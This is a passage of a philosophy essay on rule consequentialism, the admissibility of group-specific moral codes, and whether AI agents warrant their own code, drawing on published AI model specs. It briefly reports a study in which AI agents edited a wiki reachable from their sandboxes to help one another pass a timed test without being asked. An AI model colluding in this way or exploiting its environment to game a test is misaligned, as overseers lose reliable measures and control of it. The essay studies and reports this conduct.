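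That result depends on the figures. If each promise lost only 0.04 units of value, the total loss would be 40, and giving the group its own code would produce a net gain of 10. A defender of the formulation can reply that a town willing to mark out one such group will mark out others, for secrets, debts and property. Suppose there are ten such groups, and each one's code would produce a gain of 50 units and, if it were the only such code, a loss of 40. If distrust spreads and the ten codes together produce a loss of 600, having all of them is 100 units worse than having none. Jenkins's formulation takes this into account because it ranks arrangements as wholes, but the best arrangement might still include two or three of the groups.

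I don't think that alone should embarrass a rule consequentialist. Hooker already permits people to break promises to prevent disasters, and an exception for a group whose breaches do good even when everyone knows about them is much the same. Groupings that wrong people are more troubling. Jenkins expects "significant resistance" to codes that follow national, ethnic or racial boundaries, and suggests that psychological differences are among the less objectionable grounds for dividing people. The resistance counts against such codes. But if an ethnic minority had learned from childhood to accept heavier duties than everyone else, there would be less resistance, and so a weaker case against the arrangement.

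Other harms would remain, such as wasted talent and the majority's opportunities for abuse, and they are probably large enough to exclude racial codes in any realistic society. Still, many people are more certain that such codes are wrong than they are of any estimate of the harm. For them, the formulation correctly excludes racial codes, but its reason for doing so depends too heavily on such estimates.

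In practice, nobody can compare all the arrangements, because the number of groups that 1,000 people can form has 302 digits. A wide search will also produce false positives. Suppose a hospital tests 100 irrelevant traits, from handedness to month of birth, to see whether staff with any of them should have a different rule about secrets. If each test has a 5% chance of a false positive and the tests are independent, the hospital should expect five false positives, and the chance of at least one is over 99%. Consequentialists therefore have good reason to limit the kinds of group they will consider before they look at the data.

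A stranger difficulty comes from what would happen if everyone accepted the same code. Perl's *Some Question-Begging Objections to Rule Consequentialism* discusses Gideon Rosen's example of a gremlin who will do as much harm as he can if everyone ever accepts the same moral system, unless it is that of the Roman aristocracy under Caligula. People never all accept the same system, so the gremlin never acts. But his presence makes a slaveholders' code the best one for everyone to accept. Jenkins's formulation could avoid this result by giving left-handed people a code that differs from everyone else's in one trivial rule. But it would be odd for left-handed people to have their own code because of a gremlin who never acts.

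### Excluding names

Caleb Perl's *Solving the ideal worlds problem* (2021) evaluates each rule only by the actual good and bad caused by the acts that the rule classifies as right. By itself, this measure would favour a rule on which I alone may frame innocent people when doing so would save lives. The rule would get credit both for the lives I saved and for the public trust that everyone else's fair trials sustain.

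Perl therefore adds a Generality Requirement, which excludes rules that contain proper names or words like "I". The idea is that "because it's me" can't be a basic moral justification. Rawls had a similar requirement, which also excluded "rigged definite descriptions". An example might be "any sheriff born in a lighthouse on 3 May 1961", if only one sheriff fits it.

The requirement blocks the crudest gerrymandering, but it still allows the group "promisors for whom breach would pay", because that description names nobody. Perl's way of scoring rules even seems to favour that group. Suppose five people have broken promises without anyone noticing, for a total gain of 50 units. A rule that permits exactly these breaches gets credit for the 50 units and for the trust that the other 995 promisors sustain by keeping their word. The 100 units that the town would lose if people learned about the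 group don't count, because nobody has learned about it.

Perl recognizes a similar difficulty about framing the innocent. Perhaps it would do harm if everyone framed innocent people whenever the chance of detection was 10%, but do good if they did so only when the chance was 2%. Perl sets this aside by assuming that even the 2% rule would have bad results. That is reasonable for Perl's purpose of improving on existing versions of rule consequentialism, but a defence against gerrymandering can't rely on it.

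Perl also leaves the exact limits of generality to be settled by how well they fit our considered judgments. A strict limit might exclude rules about dinosaurs, and probably also rules about humans, since both words refer to particular kinds of animal. Even a code for all of humanity would then need some further reason for covering only humans.

### Limits set in advance

A second answer to the objection is to limit which groups can have codes before comparing the results. Five limits seem worth considering, each of which protects something that makes codes useful.

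A group should have its own code only if its members, and the outsiders they deal with, can tell who belongs. Otherwise people won't know what to expect from one another or whom to blame. Doctors meet this condition because patients can find out who is a doctor. The condition is hard to meet for a group such as people who would do more good by breaking a promise than by keeping it, since the person who receives the promise usually can't find out whether that is so. Applied strictly, it would also exclude undercover police officers, who may need special rules about lying. For them, it seems enough that the public knows such officers exist and what they may do, provided that someone outside the police can check who they are.

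The group should also be stable, because people need time to internalize a code. This excludes the promise group, whose membership changes from one occasion to the next. How long a group has to last should depend on how much its members have to learn. Jurors may serve for only two weeks, but that can be long enough because they need just a few special rules, such as not discussing the case at home, which a judge can explain in an hour.

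A group may have its own code only if its members can be taught separately from everyone else, because otherwise a separate code saves no effort. Medical schools and police academies make this possible for their students. But a criminal gang may also train its recruits very well, so being easy to teach is a weak reason for giving a group its own code.

A group's members should differ from other people in some ability or task that bears on the rule. This limit does the most to prevent false alarms like the hospital's, because we must have a reason to expect a benefit before we look for one. If we read "ability" too broadly, though, the promise group qualifies, since its members are able to do good by breaking their promises. We should therefore be able to describe the difference without mentioning that breaking the rule would do good. If we find such a description, and people can recognize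 when it applies, we may simply have found a good exception for everyone to learn.

The same limit can exclude too much. The sixty villagers who give up water to save the well needn't differ from the other forty in any relevant way. If the village draws lots, the draw gives the sixty a task that the others don't have. That should be enough for them to have their own code when somebody has to do the task and it doesn't matter who. In Woodard's smaller example, two walkers find an injured person, and one should stay while the other goes for help. They don't need different codes, because "help those in great need" covers both acts.

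Finally, people shouldn't be able to choose their group to escape a duty. If pacifists are exempt from military service and anyone can claim to be a pacifist once called up, the duty will fall mainly on honest people. But denying the exemption to everyone who chose their convictions would be unfair to sincere pacifists. Requiring exempt pacifists to do civilian service of similar length and difficulty would remove most of the reason to pretend.

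A consequentialist can justify all five limits as a public policy for drawing groups, because people who propose groups make mistakes and often favour themselves, just like people who decide case by case whether to keep their promises. Woodard's restriction to practices lacks this kind of rationale. But limits justified this way can't be absolute. If there were very strong evidence that a group outside the limits should have its own code, a consequentialist would have to make an exception. Someone who wants to exclude racial codes whatever their results will have to appeal to fairness as well.

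### Testing the two answers

The two answers agree more often than their reasoning suggests:

| Group | If consequences choose | Under limits set in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | Own code | Own code |
| Left-handed surgeons | Own code if it seems to do more good | Own rules only where handedness matters |
| The rich | Own code if few people change class | A conditional rule is better |
| National groups | Own code if the benefits outweigh the resentment | Own rules only where conditions or institutions differ |
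| A self-declared elite | Own code if false claims are rare | No extra freedom, but heavier duties allowed |

These verdicts rest partly on judgement. Perl points out that philosophers have no empirical method to match a development economist's for comparing rules, even though rule consequentialists use their moral judgements as evidence. Perl takes a possible reply from John Stuart Mill, who thought that people had learned from long experience what effects actions tend to have. If so, our sense that judges are a suitable group and left-handed surgeons aren't may be better evidence than invented figures. But societies also have long experience of castes, and the people at the top had the most say in what lessons to draw from it.

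Judges are the easy case for a separate code. Their appointment is public, they usually serve for years, they can be trained together, and their task explains why they need special rules about gifts and impartiality. Their duty about gifts has to continue after they leave the job, as doctors' duty to keep secrets does.

Left-handed surgeons are easy to identify and unlikely to become right-handed, but handedness has nothing to do with keeping secrets. It does matter for some safety rules. A left-handed surgeon might have a duty to check before an operation that suitable instruments are available, which a right-handed colleague can usually take for granted. So we should ask whether a difference matters for a particular rule, rather than whether it justifies a separate code for the group. If we choose groups by consequences alone, a false alarm in the hospital's records could lead us to give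 left-handed surgeons a different rule about secrets too.

Wealth bears on how much people should give, but a separate code for wealthier people is a clumsy way to take account of this, because wealth can be hidden, it changes, and it comes in degrees. Suppose the code for people earning 50,000 or more requires them to give away a tenth, and the code for everyone else requires nothing. Someone who earns 52,000 keeps 46,800, while someone who earns 49,999 keeps all of it. Anyone earning between 50,000 and about 55,500 would have more left by earning just under 50,000. A single rule requiring everyone to give a certain share of whatever they earn above 50,000 avoids this problem, and people can follow it when their incomes change.

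National groups shouldn't have separate codes when nationality is irrelevant to the rule, even though these groups are usually recognizable, fairly stable and easy to teach through schools. If a cold country needs a stronger duty to shelter travellers, the reason is the cold, so people in any other cold country should have the same duty. The Generality Requirement supports this by excluding rules that name a country, but it may exclude too much. Perl suggests that a rule requiring people to save only those in their "immediate" surroundings isn't general enough, because the word refers back to the agent. By that standard, "pay taxes to your own country" and "look after your own children" also seem to fail. A rule consequentialist has good reason to keep both, since everyone can learn them and they divide up necessary work.

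A self-declared elite fails two of the limits if its code gives it more freedom, because outsiders can't tell who really has good judgement and people can join simply to escape the ordinary rules. Under Jenkins's formulation, members could get this freedom on their word alone, unless false claims were common. These problems don't arise if a group's code imposes heavier duties instead. If a group of friends publicly promise to give away a fifth of their income, nobody needs to check that they are unusually generous. They escape no duty by joining, and other people can hold them to their promise.

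## The argument for a separate code for AI agents

Hooker's test assumes that those who learn a code start as human children, as judges, surgeons and the rich all did. In a footnote to his formula, which *Hooker's Consequentialism and the Depth of Moral Experience* (2009) reproduces, he says that different codes would probably be best if genetic engineering altered human beings. By 2008, Hooker and Fletcher had widened this exception to cover "some other technological breakthrough" that gives future generations different natures from ours, citing Hooker's exchange with Richard Arneson.

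AI agents are computer systems that carry out tasks with some independence, such as negotiating a price. They aren't a future generation of humans, so strictly speaking the exception doesn't cover them. But the reason for the exception seems to apply. If people with redesigned brains would need a different code, learners with no brains at all presumably would too. Hooker and Fletcher don't draw this conclusion, and recent writing on AI tends to mention rule consequentialism only in passing, so the argument is an inference from the general theory:

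1. Which code is ideal depends on the nature of those who learn it.
2. AI agents differ from humans in how hard they are to teach, how self-interested they are by nature, how many there are, and how likely they are to make the same mistake together.
3. Because of these differences, two codes would do more good than one conditional code.
4. AI agents are an admissible group, meaning one that may have its own code.
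5. So AI agents should have their own code.

The first premise follows from counting internalization costs. According to Jenkins, these depend on a code's size, its complexity and its distance from people's natural tendencies, and that distance varies with the learner.

One objection to a separate code comes from moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are, they don't depend on the details of human or AI nature, and humans and machines could both discover them. A rule consequentialist can agree, because the objective truth would be the principle that the best code determines right and wrong, and that principle could give different rules to different learners.

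Hooker could also calculate the best code for humans and hold everyone else to it. A country does something similar when it applies its traffic laws to foreign drivers. This would work for rules such as the one against theft, but it fits badly with Hooker's footnote, where he expects the best codes to change when the learners change.

### Four differences

Each generation of humans has to be taught morality anew, but a developer can train an AI model once and then run many copies of it. If instilling a rule takes a million units of effort and the developer runs ten million copies, each copy's share is a tenth of a unit. The real saving is smaller, because developers replace their models and have to check that each new one has internalized the rule.

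AI systems can also work without fatigue, partiality or self-interest, as Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) point out in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*. This would affect most of the rules that Hooker and Fletcher expect to find in the ideal code for humans:

| Rule for humans | What changes for an AI agent |
|---|---|
| Don't injure others, steal or break promises | Nothing |
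| Give family and friends special weight when spending your own resources | It has no family and usually spends someone else's resources |
| Do good for others, up to a significant total sacrifice | It may sacrifice nothing, so the limit never applies |
| Prevent disasters, up to a significant total sacrifice | The same, and a false alarm may spread to every copy |
| You needn't be kind to people who refuse to be kind to you | It has little need of this protection |

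The limit on sacrifice keeps the duty to help from taking over a person's life. An agent that loses nothing by helping would never reach that limit, so it could keep helping people indefinitely, including those who would rather be left alone. Its code needs some other limit, such as acting only within the task somebody has given it.

However, AI agents may have interests that need restraining. Earp and colleagues note that a system with goals may need electricity, computing power or information to achieve them, and that these needs could conflict with people's. The system's provider is usually a company, which may profit if users become dependent on the system. A rule against favouring the provider over the user could therefore serve some of the same purposes as rules against selfishness in humans.

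Large numbers matter most when the agents make the same mistakes. Suppose 1,000 people each have a 1% chance of misreading an exception. If their mistakes are independent, about ten will misread it. With 1,000 copies of one model, there might instead be a 99% chance that none misreads it and a 1% chance that all do. The expected number of mistakes is ten in both cases, so if every mistake does the same harm, the expected harm is also the same.

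The expected harm is much greater for the copies than for the people if the harm builds up, as when many agents sell the same shares at once. If the total harm equals the square of the number of mistakes, the expected harm is about 110 units for the people and 10,000 for the copies. A code for AI agents should therefore be stricter about exceptions that many copies might use together. But a developer who discovers a shared mistake may be able to correct it in every copy, which no teacher can do with people.

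AI agents can also act alike because they copy one another. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, studied thousands of agents that found a small public wiki they could edit from inside their sandboxes, the closed environments they ran in. The agents used the wiki to help one another pass a timed test, though nobody had asked them to cooperate. Each agent lasted about an hour and remembered nothing afterwards. Three simple models of copying reproduce how the agents chose where to write, what to call themselves and how to word their messages. Humans copy one another too, so the difference between them and AI agents is one of degree. But because agents can copy one another, using models from several developers wouldn't by itself guarantee independent mistakes.

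### Two codes or one long one

The third premise needs more than a difference between the learners. Suppose a code of k rules does 12k − k² units of good for each agent who has it, and each rule takes c units to instil. The net value, 12k − k² − ck, is highest when k = (12 − c)/2.

| Cost of instilling each rule | Best number of rules | Good done | Total cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 20 | 16 | 4 |
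| 2 | 5 | 35 | 10 | 25 |
| 0 | 6 | 36 | 0 | 36 |

Suppose the cost of learning each rule is 8 units for a human and 2 for an AI agent, and there are nine AI agents for every human. The average cost would be 2.6 per rule, and the best unconditional code for all of them would have five rules. Each human would then bear a cost of 40 units to learn rules that do 35 units of good. Humans would have to learn a longer code because learning is easy for AI agents, which is Portmore's objection with machines in place of the Zargonians.

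A conditional code avoids this result. It could have two rules for everyone and three that begin "if you are an AI agent". But if humans had to internalize those three rules as well, each would need another 24 units to learn rules they would never have occasion to follow. They would become more disposed to object when an AI agent broke the rules, but that is probably not worth 24 units. It should usually be enough to tell people about the rules, as with doctors' confidentiality.

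Having separate codes saves effort only for humans, who would not have to learn most of the rules that apply only to AI agents. AI agents can learn the human code easily, and they need to know it to deal with people. So the best arrangement is probably two overlapping codes, in which AI agents have most of the human rules and some extra ones. A few of the extra rules, such as "An AI agent must not pretend to be human", may be so short and important that humans should internalize them too.

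Most of the objections to separate codes for rich and poor are weaker against a separate code for AI agents. Nobody has to divide a class of children to teach them different codes, and no AI agent will later become a human. If AI systems have no welfare, they can't suffer from belonging to a lower caste. Earp and colleagues assume that current systems and their near successors aren't sentient, but acknowledge that philosophers dispute this. If the assumption is false, the objection about caste applies here too. Suikkanen's worry about interactions between people with different codes remains, because humans and AI agents deal with each other all the time.

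### Cheap learning revives the collapse objection

In the example, the best code grows from two rules to six as the cost per rule falls from 8 to 0. This is awkward for rule consequentialists, whose usual reply to the collapse objection is that exceptions are hard to teach and easy to abuse. An AI agent that learned easily and had no selfish motive would weaken both parts of that reply.

A formula in *On Consequentialism and Fairness* (2020) makes the problem clearer. It treats a code as a policy, π, which gives the probability of each action in each possible state of the world. The best policy is

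π* = argmax over π in Π of E[Σ γᵗ v(sₜ₊₁)]

Here v is the value of a state, γ is a discount factor that reduces the weight of later states, and Π is the set of policies we can choose from. If Π contains every possible policy, following the best one means doing the best available act in every state, as act consequentialism requires. Rule consequentialism differs from act consequentialism only if Π excludes such policies. For humans, Π excludes them because they are too hard to learn, but this reason no longer applies if learning takes no time or effort.

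But this formula makes the next state depend only on the present state and the action, so it leaves out the effects of what other people believe about the agent's policy. An agent that is willing to break promises can do harm before it breaks any, because people will stop relying on it.

The same consequence explains why the best code in the example stops at six rules even when learning is free. If the agent applies its rules correctly, another good rule won't make its own conduct worse. The loss must come from other people, who find an agent with many exceptions harder to predict and trust. We can write this loss as wk², where w was 1 in the example. With free learning, the best number of rules is then 6/w, which is twelve if w falls to a half and sixty if it falls to a tenth. Any w above zero sets a limit, but the limit could be so high that it hardly restrains the agent.

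Two things could make w smaller for machines than for people. A developer can test a copy of an agent on thousands of cases before anyone relies on it, and agents that deal only with other agents might be able to check one another's rules directly. People and machines could then trust a code far too complicated for any of them to remember.

However, you may be able to predict an agent's policy and still be unable to rely on the agent. Suppose you know that an agent will break its promise to you whenever that would do one more unit of good than keeping it. You still can't plan around the promise, because you don't know what opportunities to do more good will arise.

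This also shows that the number of rules is a poor measure of how close a code is to act consequentialism. "Do the best act available" is a single rule, and a very capable agent might need no other. Ignorance, bias and the effort of calculation all count against giving humans that rule. If a machine were ideally capable and impartial, the case against giving it the rule would rest almost entirely on other people's need for assurance.

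That need seems to be enough for promises, secrets and honest answers, where people plan around what the agent will do. Secret exceptions don't easily avoid it, for the same reason as with the surgeons. The code covers every copy of the agent, and the more copies use an exception, the more likely it is that one will be exposed.

Elsewhere the need for assurance is weaker. Nobody relies on an agent to sort old files in a particular order, so the code might as well tell it to use whatever order is best. This collapse into act consequentialism is harmless. Ross's case of the two dying men is harder. Suppose an AI agent makes a promise to a man who then dies, and nobody else will ever know about it. A public exception for such cases would worry people who care what happens after their deaths, but perhaps not very much. If breaking the promise would do a little more good, a rule consequentialist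 may have to allow it. Anyone who accepts rule consequentialism because it fits Ross's verdict that the promise should be kept has less reason to accept it for such agents.

Unfamiliar situations can also bring back act consequentialism. *Accounting for Context* (2026) argues that rule utilitarianism performs poorly in them, because a rule may be mistaken and the agent should then reason from first principles. But an AI agent allowed to do this would be close to following act consequentialism whenever it judged a situation to be new, and its copies might all make the same judgement. Since AI agents are easy to teach, it is safer for the agent to stop and ask, and for the developer to add a rule for next time. Emergencies need some rules in advance, because the agent has no time to ask.

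It also matters whether developers teach an agent the code or the theory behind it. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) includes a constitution for a consequentialist agent, one article of which defines rule consequentialism. An agent that learned only that theory would have to work out the rules for itself, and people would have no list of rules to rely on.

### Are AI agents an admissible group?

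The five limits on groups, which are set before results are compared, are a reasonable test of the fourth premise. AI agents do well on two of them, because developers can teach agents separately from humans, and because the differences between agents and humans in self-interest and shared error are directly relevant to some of the rules.

AI agents less clearly meet the condition of being recognizable. Readers often can't tell whether a human or a machine wrote a message, so the group may meet this condition only if its code requires AI agents to identify themselves. This isn't circular, since police officers also become recognizable partly by following a rule about uniforms. But an AI agent that ignored the rule would be hard to detect.

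Stability is also doubtful, because an update can change an AI system's behaviour overnight even though it remains an AI system. Earp and colleagues give the example of the companion chatbot Replika, which stopped responding to sexual advances after an update. Some users reported that this harmed them. A code for AI agents should therefore include rules for such changes, such as a requirement to give users notice.

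The last limit was that people shouldn't be able to choose their group to escape a duty. Humans can't become AI agents, but they can act through them. Suppose the human code forbids lying about a house's damp walls and the AI code merely permits silence about defects. A seller could then avoid the duty of honesty by having an agent answer the buyer's questions. To prevent this, the code for AI agents shouldn't let them do anything on a person's behalf that the person may not do.

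This condition makes a more permissive code for machines much less attractive. It still allows a stricter code, as well as different rules for acts no human could do, such as running a thousand copies of oneself.

### Can a machine be subject to a code?

Some philosophers would reject the argument at an earlier step, because they doubt that AI systems are moral agents. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) criticizes the inference that machines need an ethics because they act in ethically relevant ways, and suggests that there may currently be no artificial moral agents.

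James Moor's typology of ethical agents, which Czyszczoń (2025) reassesses in light of European AI law, has four levels. Ethical-impact agents only affect people's interests, as a watch does when it helps someone keep an appointment. Implicit agents have safeguards built in, explicit agents can reason with ethical principles, and full moral agents are like ordinary adults. A watch can't have a moral code in any interesting sense, but an explicit agent can at least use one, even if it isn't a full moral agent.

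Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, argues that what we now call AI ethics is really an extension of the ethics of designers, and sometimes of users. For a system to have an ethics of its own, Lu requires three capacities:

- **Moral reasoning:** it can work out which principles it should follow.
- **Moral intentionality:** it intends to do what is right according to those principles.
- **Moral reflection:** it can criticize and revise its own principles.

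Lu denies that current language models, the systems behind most chatbots, have these capacities, partly because they produce moral judgements by predicting the next piece of text. This reason is weak by Lu's own standard, which concerns what a system can do and doesn't require it to work as a human does. Lu gives the example of AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at the board game Go. It chose moves by calculating its chances of winning, yet professionals learned from studying its moves.

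Lu's standard is also higher than rule consequentialism needs. Most people learn their moral rules from parents and teachers, and those rules apply to them whether or not they could have derived them. A better test is whether the agent can internalize a rule. An AI system that recites a rule against lying and then lies is like the small child in Paulson's account who can repeat an instruction but hasn't yet learned to act on it. A system that follows the rule without a reminder does for itself at least part of what a teacher would otherwise do.

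But Hooker's kind of internalization includes guilt, and he wants to tie wrongness closely to blame. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) argues that punishment can't mean the same for machines as for people, so responsibility must stay with the people and organizations that develop and use them. If blaming a machine makes no sense, Hooker has good reason to deny that its acts are morally wrong, even if it follows rules well.

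On this view, the supposed AI code is part of its makers' duties. The human code would contain a conditional rule such as "if you build AI agents, make them keep users' secrets", and there would still be one moral code for everyone. The argument's conclusion would then be false as stated, but the reasons behind it would still matter. We would still have to decide which behaviour developers should build in, and the differences between machines and humans would still affect the answer.

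The two views differ about particular cases. Suppose a developer tests an agent as carefully as the best rules require, and the agent still reveals a patient's secret. If the agent is subject to the code, it has acted wrongly. If only the makers have duties, perhaps nobody has done wrong, although the developer should still repair the fault and compensate the patient. On either view, a developer who carelessly releases an untested agent has done wrong, even if the agent never reveals a secret. So the makers need rules about testing and repair whether or not the agent is subject to the code.

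The view about makers' duties seems right for any system that we can't sensibly blame, but it may not remain right for all systems. A machine that met Lu's conditions would raise a new difficulty, because it could reject the code its makers had taught it. Hooker's test allows for a tenth of people to reject the code, and we naturally imagine them scattered through the population. If most of the world's AI agents ran on one model and that model rejected the code, nearly all of them might reject it at once.

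### A code for a kind or codes for roles

Even if AI agents should have different rules from humans, they may not all need the same code. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, rather than people's preferences or "human normativity writ large". For example, a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A general-purpose assistant should act as a good assistant would, which includes admitting uncertainty about what the user wants, leaving hard choices to the user and refusing to harm others.

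Earp and colleagues show how much a chatbot's role can matter. In their example, a user says they are lonely and depressed, and the chatbot replies that it can't discuss their personal life and recommends looking for help elsewhere. This would be a bad failure for a mental health screener, but it might be a sensible boundary for a maths tutor or a financial adviser.

Several rules would differ between a tutor, an adviser and a negotiator:

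| | Tutor | Adviser | Negotiator |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Giving the answer** | Often hold it back so that the pupil learns | Give it, with reasons | Tell the client, not the other side |
| **Whose interests come first** | The pupil's | The client's | The client's, within limits of honesty |
| **What to keep private** | The pupil's mistakes | The client's finances | Also the lowest price the client will accept |

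None of these rules is specific to AI. A human tutor shouldn't do the pupil's homework either, and a human negotiator should also keep secret the lowest price the client would accept. So most of the rules for an AI agent in a role could come from the code for humans in that role. A code for AI agents as a group would add only the rules they need because they are machines, such as rules about identifying themselves, imitating other agents and favouring their provider.

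Some rules for human roles would need to change for AI agents because they assume human limits. Human tutors work limited hours, so they hardly need a rule about discouraging pupils from asking for help in the middle of the night. An AI tutor is always available, and Earp and colleagues worry that constant availability could make people dependent or less interested in human company. An AI tutor might therefore need a rule about encouraging pupils to try a problem alone or ask a friend.

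Role codes also leave gaps, as Goodin saw in the case of the patient without a doctor. If the lonely user's message suggests a risk of suicide, a maths tutor shouldn't just change the subject. All AI agents that talk to people could share a rule to direct anyone in danger to urgent help. A common minimum like this is especially useful because one system can be both a tutor and an adviser in the same conversation, and the user may not notice the change.

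*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument, inferring that no single ethical system would suit every situation. Rule consequentialism is compatible with this, since one theory can support many role codes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues disagree with rule consequentialism more deeply. They allow that their approach might have a rule-consequentialist justification, but they prefer to base the standards on fair agreement, because people are unlikely ever to agree on one scale for ranking consequences. This is a fair challenge to anyone who wants to calculate the best code. A rule consequentialist can use negotiation to discover how a rule would affect different people, but can't treat the agreement itself as what makes the rule right.

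Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that people could settle the norms for each system as they design it, or in advance for whole classes of system. The second option is better for rules that strangers rely on, because someone who receives an offer from an AI negotiator has no time to study that system's rules.

### Choosing the human and AI codes together

The human and AI codes have to fit each other, for the same reason that doctors' and patients' codes do. Suppose that 10% of an AI adviser's answers are wrong and that relying on a wrong answer loses 100 units. Checking an answer takes a person 6 units of effort and always catches any mistake. The adviser could flag its doubtful answers, which would take 1 unit per answer on average. It would flag 20% of its answers, including 90% of the wrong ones.

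| Expected loss per answer | AI flags doubtful answers | AI doesn't flag |
|---|---|---|
| People check every answer | 7 | 6 |
| People check only flagged answers | 3.2 | 10 |
| People check nothing | 11 | 10 |

The lowest loss is 3.2, made up of 1 for flagging, 1.2 for checking and 1 for the mistakes that get through. But suppose people now check everything and the AI doesn't flag, which gives a loss of 6. If we change only the AI code, flagging raises the loss to 7. If we change only the human code, checking less raises it to 10. Each change looks bad on its own, so we find the better arrangement only by changing both codes together.

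AI agents' conduct may also change how people treat one another. Earp and colleagues cite early evidence that people who deal with AI agents come to expect immediate help from human agents too. A rule that an AI assistant must always answer at once could therefore do good in each conversation and still make people less patient with nurses and shop staff. An assessment of the rule that assumed people's expectations stay the same would miss this effect.

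The two codes also change at different speeds. A developer can give every copy of an adviser the flagging rule in a day, but people may take years to stop checking everything, or to stop trusting unflagged answers after the flags become unreliable. During those years the loss is 7 units per answer, which is worse than before. Once people have adjusted, the change saves 2.8 units per answer, which makes up for each year of the transition in a little over four months. The change is therefore worth making if the developer then leaves the rule in place.

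## Written codes for AI systems and what people expect of machines

AI developers already publish rules like the adviser's. Anthropic has a constitution for its Claude models, and OpenAI has the Model Spec, reorganized on 29 October 2026, for its GPT models. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) starts from the premise that developers around the world now publish such documents but have little independent guidance on how to write them.

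Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, calls the Spec deontological, meaning that it consists of principles and rules of action, and contrasts it with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. A rule consequentialist can still learn from both documents, because the companies usually give a reason when they hold a machine to a different standard from a person in a similar job, and some of those reasons would support a separate code.

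### Who the codes are for

Anthropic wrote *Claude's Constitution* mainly for Claude. It uses words like "virtue" and "wisdom" because Anthropic expects Claude, which has learned from so much human text, to draw on human concepts in its reasoning. This qualifies the idea that AI agents are wholly new learners. If a model picks up human moral concepts before anyone teaches it a code, a code close to human morality should be easier to instil than one that departs far from it.

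OpenAI wrote the Spec mainly for human readers. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that employees, users and policymakers need a text they can debate, and that publishing the intended behaviour helps people tell whether a model's odd behaviour is a fault. This is close to Hooker's demand that a code be fit for everyone to know about. Anthropic also publishes its constitution, so neither company relies on a secret code. However, a text written to teach a model may not be the best one for telling users what to expect.

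OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by their source, in what OpenAI calls a chain of command. The highest level consists of "root" rules, which are mostly prohibitions and which nobody can override. OpenAI's other instructions come next, followed by those of developers who build products on the model, and then those of users. Guidelines rank lowest, and even a hint can override them. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a pirate implicitly overrides the guideline against swearing. Mowshowitz finds this hierarchy essentially unchanged in the new version.

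OpenAI also separates the aim of its code from the aim of its models. The company's goal is to benefit humanity, but it writes that this is "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". It wants models to follow the chain of command even when some people would dislike the result in a particular case. Rawls makes the same distinction between the legislator, who considers the good of society, and the judge, who applies the law.

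OpenAI's reason differs from Rawls's. OpenAI says that it values human autonomy and intellectual freedom, and that a company would be settling moral questions for everybody if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of the social good. This argument is about who has the authority to decide, so it would apply even if the company never made a moral mistake. A rule consequentialist could instead support the same rule because one company's moral mistake would spread to every copy of its model.

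### Honesty

Most people think it is fine to say you love a present you dislike. Under the January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, Claude shouldn't tell even white lies like this. Part of Anthropic's reason is that honesty is central to cooperation and to ethics generally, which applies to people as well. Anthropic also gives a reason specific to AI, which is that as these systems become more capable and influential, it matters more that people can trust what the systems tell them.

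Invented figures show how the second reason could justify a stricter rule for machines. Suppose 100 people show someone an essay, and 30 of the essays are bad. Praise that the writer believes is worth 4 units, praise that the writer discounts as politeness is worth 1, and criticism hurts by 3. (This ignores whatever the writers learn from the criticism, which would help the case for honesty.)

| | Writers expect honesty | Writers expect white lies |
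|---|---|---|
| **Reader is honest** | 280 − 90 = 190 | 70 − 90 = −20 |
| **Reader tells white lies** | 400, until writers find out | 100 |

The figure of 400 can't last, because writers who discover the lies will stop believing the praise. The two lasting arrangements are honesty that people expect, worth 190, and white lies that people expect, worth 100. Honesty is better, but switching to it from white lies would yield −20 until people stopped expecting the lies. Expectations about a new kind of machine are less settled, so its developer may be able to start with honesty.

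So machines and people could have different rules about white lies even if the same essays, writers and feelings were involved. The example shows only that people would find it harder than machines to stop telling white lies, not that white lies are right for people.

The two companies' rules on honesty also differ. In its March 2026 account, OpenAI treats truthfulness and objectivity as defaults that a user can override, but only with an explicit instruction, so that any departure is visible. Someone who uses both companies' models must therefore keep track of two codes. A person who gave the instruction can do this, but a third party who reads the result without having seen the instruction cannot.

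### Acting on one's own judgement

Suppose an accountant discovers that a client is defrauding pensioners, and the client's managers ignore her. She may be justified in going to the police, and in some places the law requires it. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude often starts from what an exemplary professional would do in its position, then adjusts for its own circumstances. Here the adjustment is large, because at least for now Claude should more or less rule out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without authorization, although it can raise concerns or refuse to continue.

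Anthropic admits that this departs from what an exemplary professional might do. It gives three reasons: Claude's judgement about such cases isn't yet good enough, mistakes could do serious harm, and society has no established way of handling reports from an AI. The first two concern uncertainty and consequences. The third resembles the point about patients and doctors, that a rule for one group works only if other people know how to respond to it, as the police do when an accountant gives them a statement.

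The constitution also lists general differences between Claude and a human professional. Claude often can't check who it is talking to or pause to consult a colleague, people deliberately try to trick it, and copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Anthropic arrived at the concern about shared mistakes without using Hooker's theory, which is some evidence that the concern is real.

OpenAI limits its models' initiative in a different area. One of its examples is a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. A human consultant could turn the work down or begin with the ethics of selling cigarettes. OpenAI wants its model to simply help, and counts an answer that stresses the need for an ethical justification as a violation. The reason is again intellectual freedom. It applies more strongly to a system that very many people use than to one consultant, because a client turned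 down by one consultant can hire another.

The 2025 Spec tells the model to do nothing if two root rules conflict. This is understandable because the rules are mostly prohibitions, and a model that does nothing usually breaks none of them. It would be a terrible rule for a lifeguard, whom swimmers rely on to act, and it would become a worse rule for AI agents if they took over more jobs like that.

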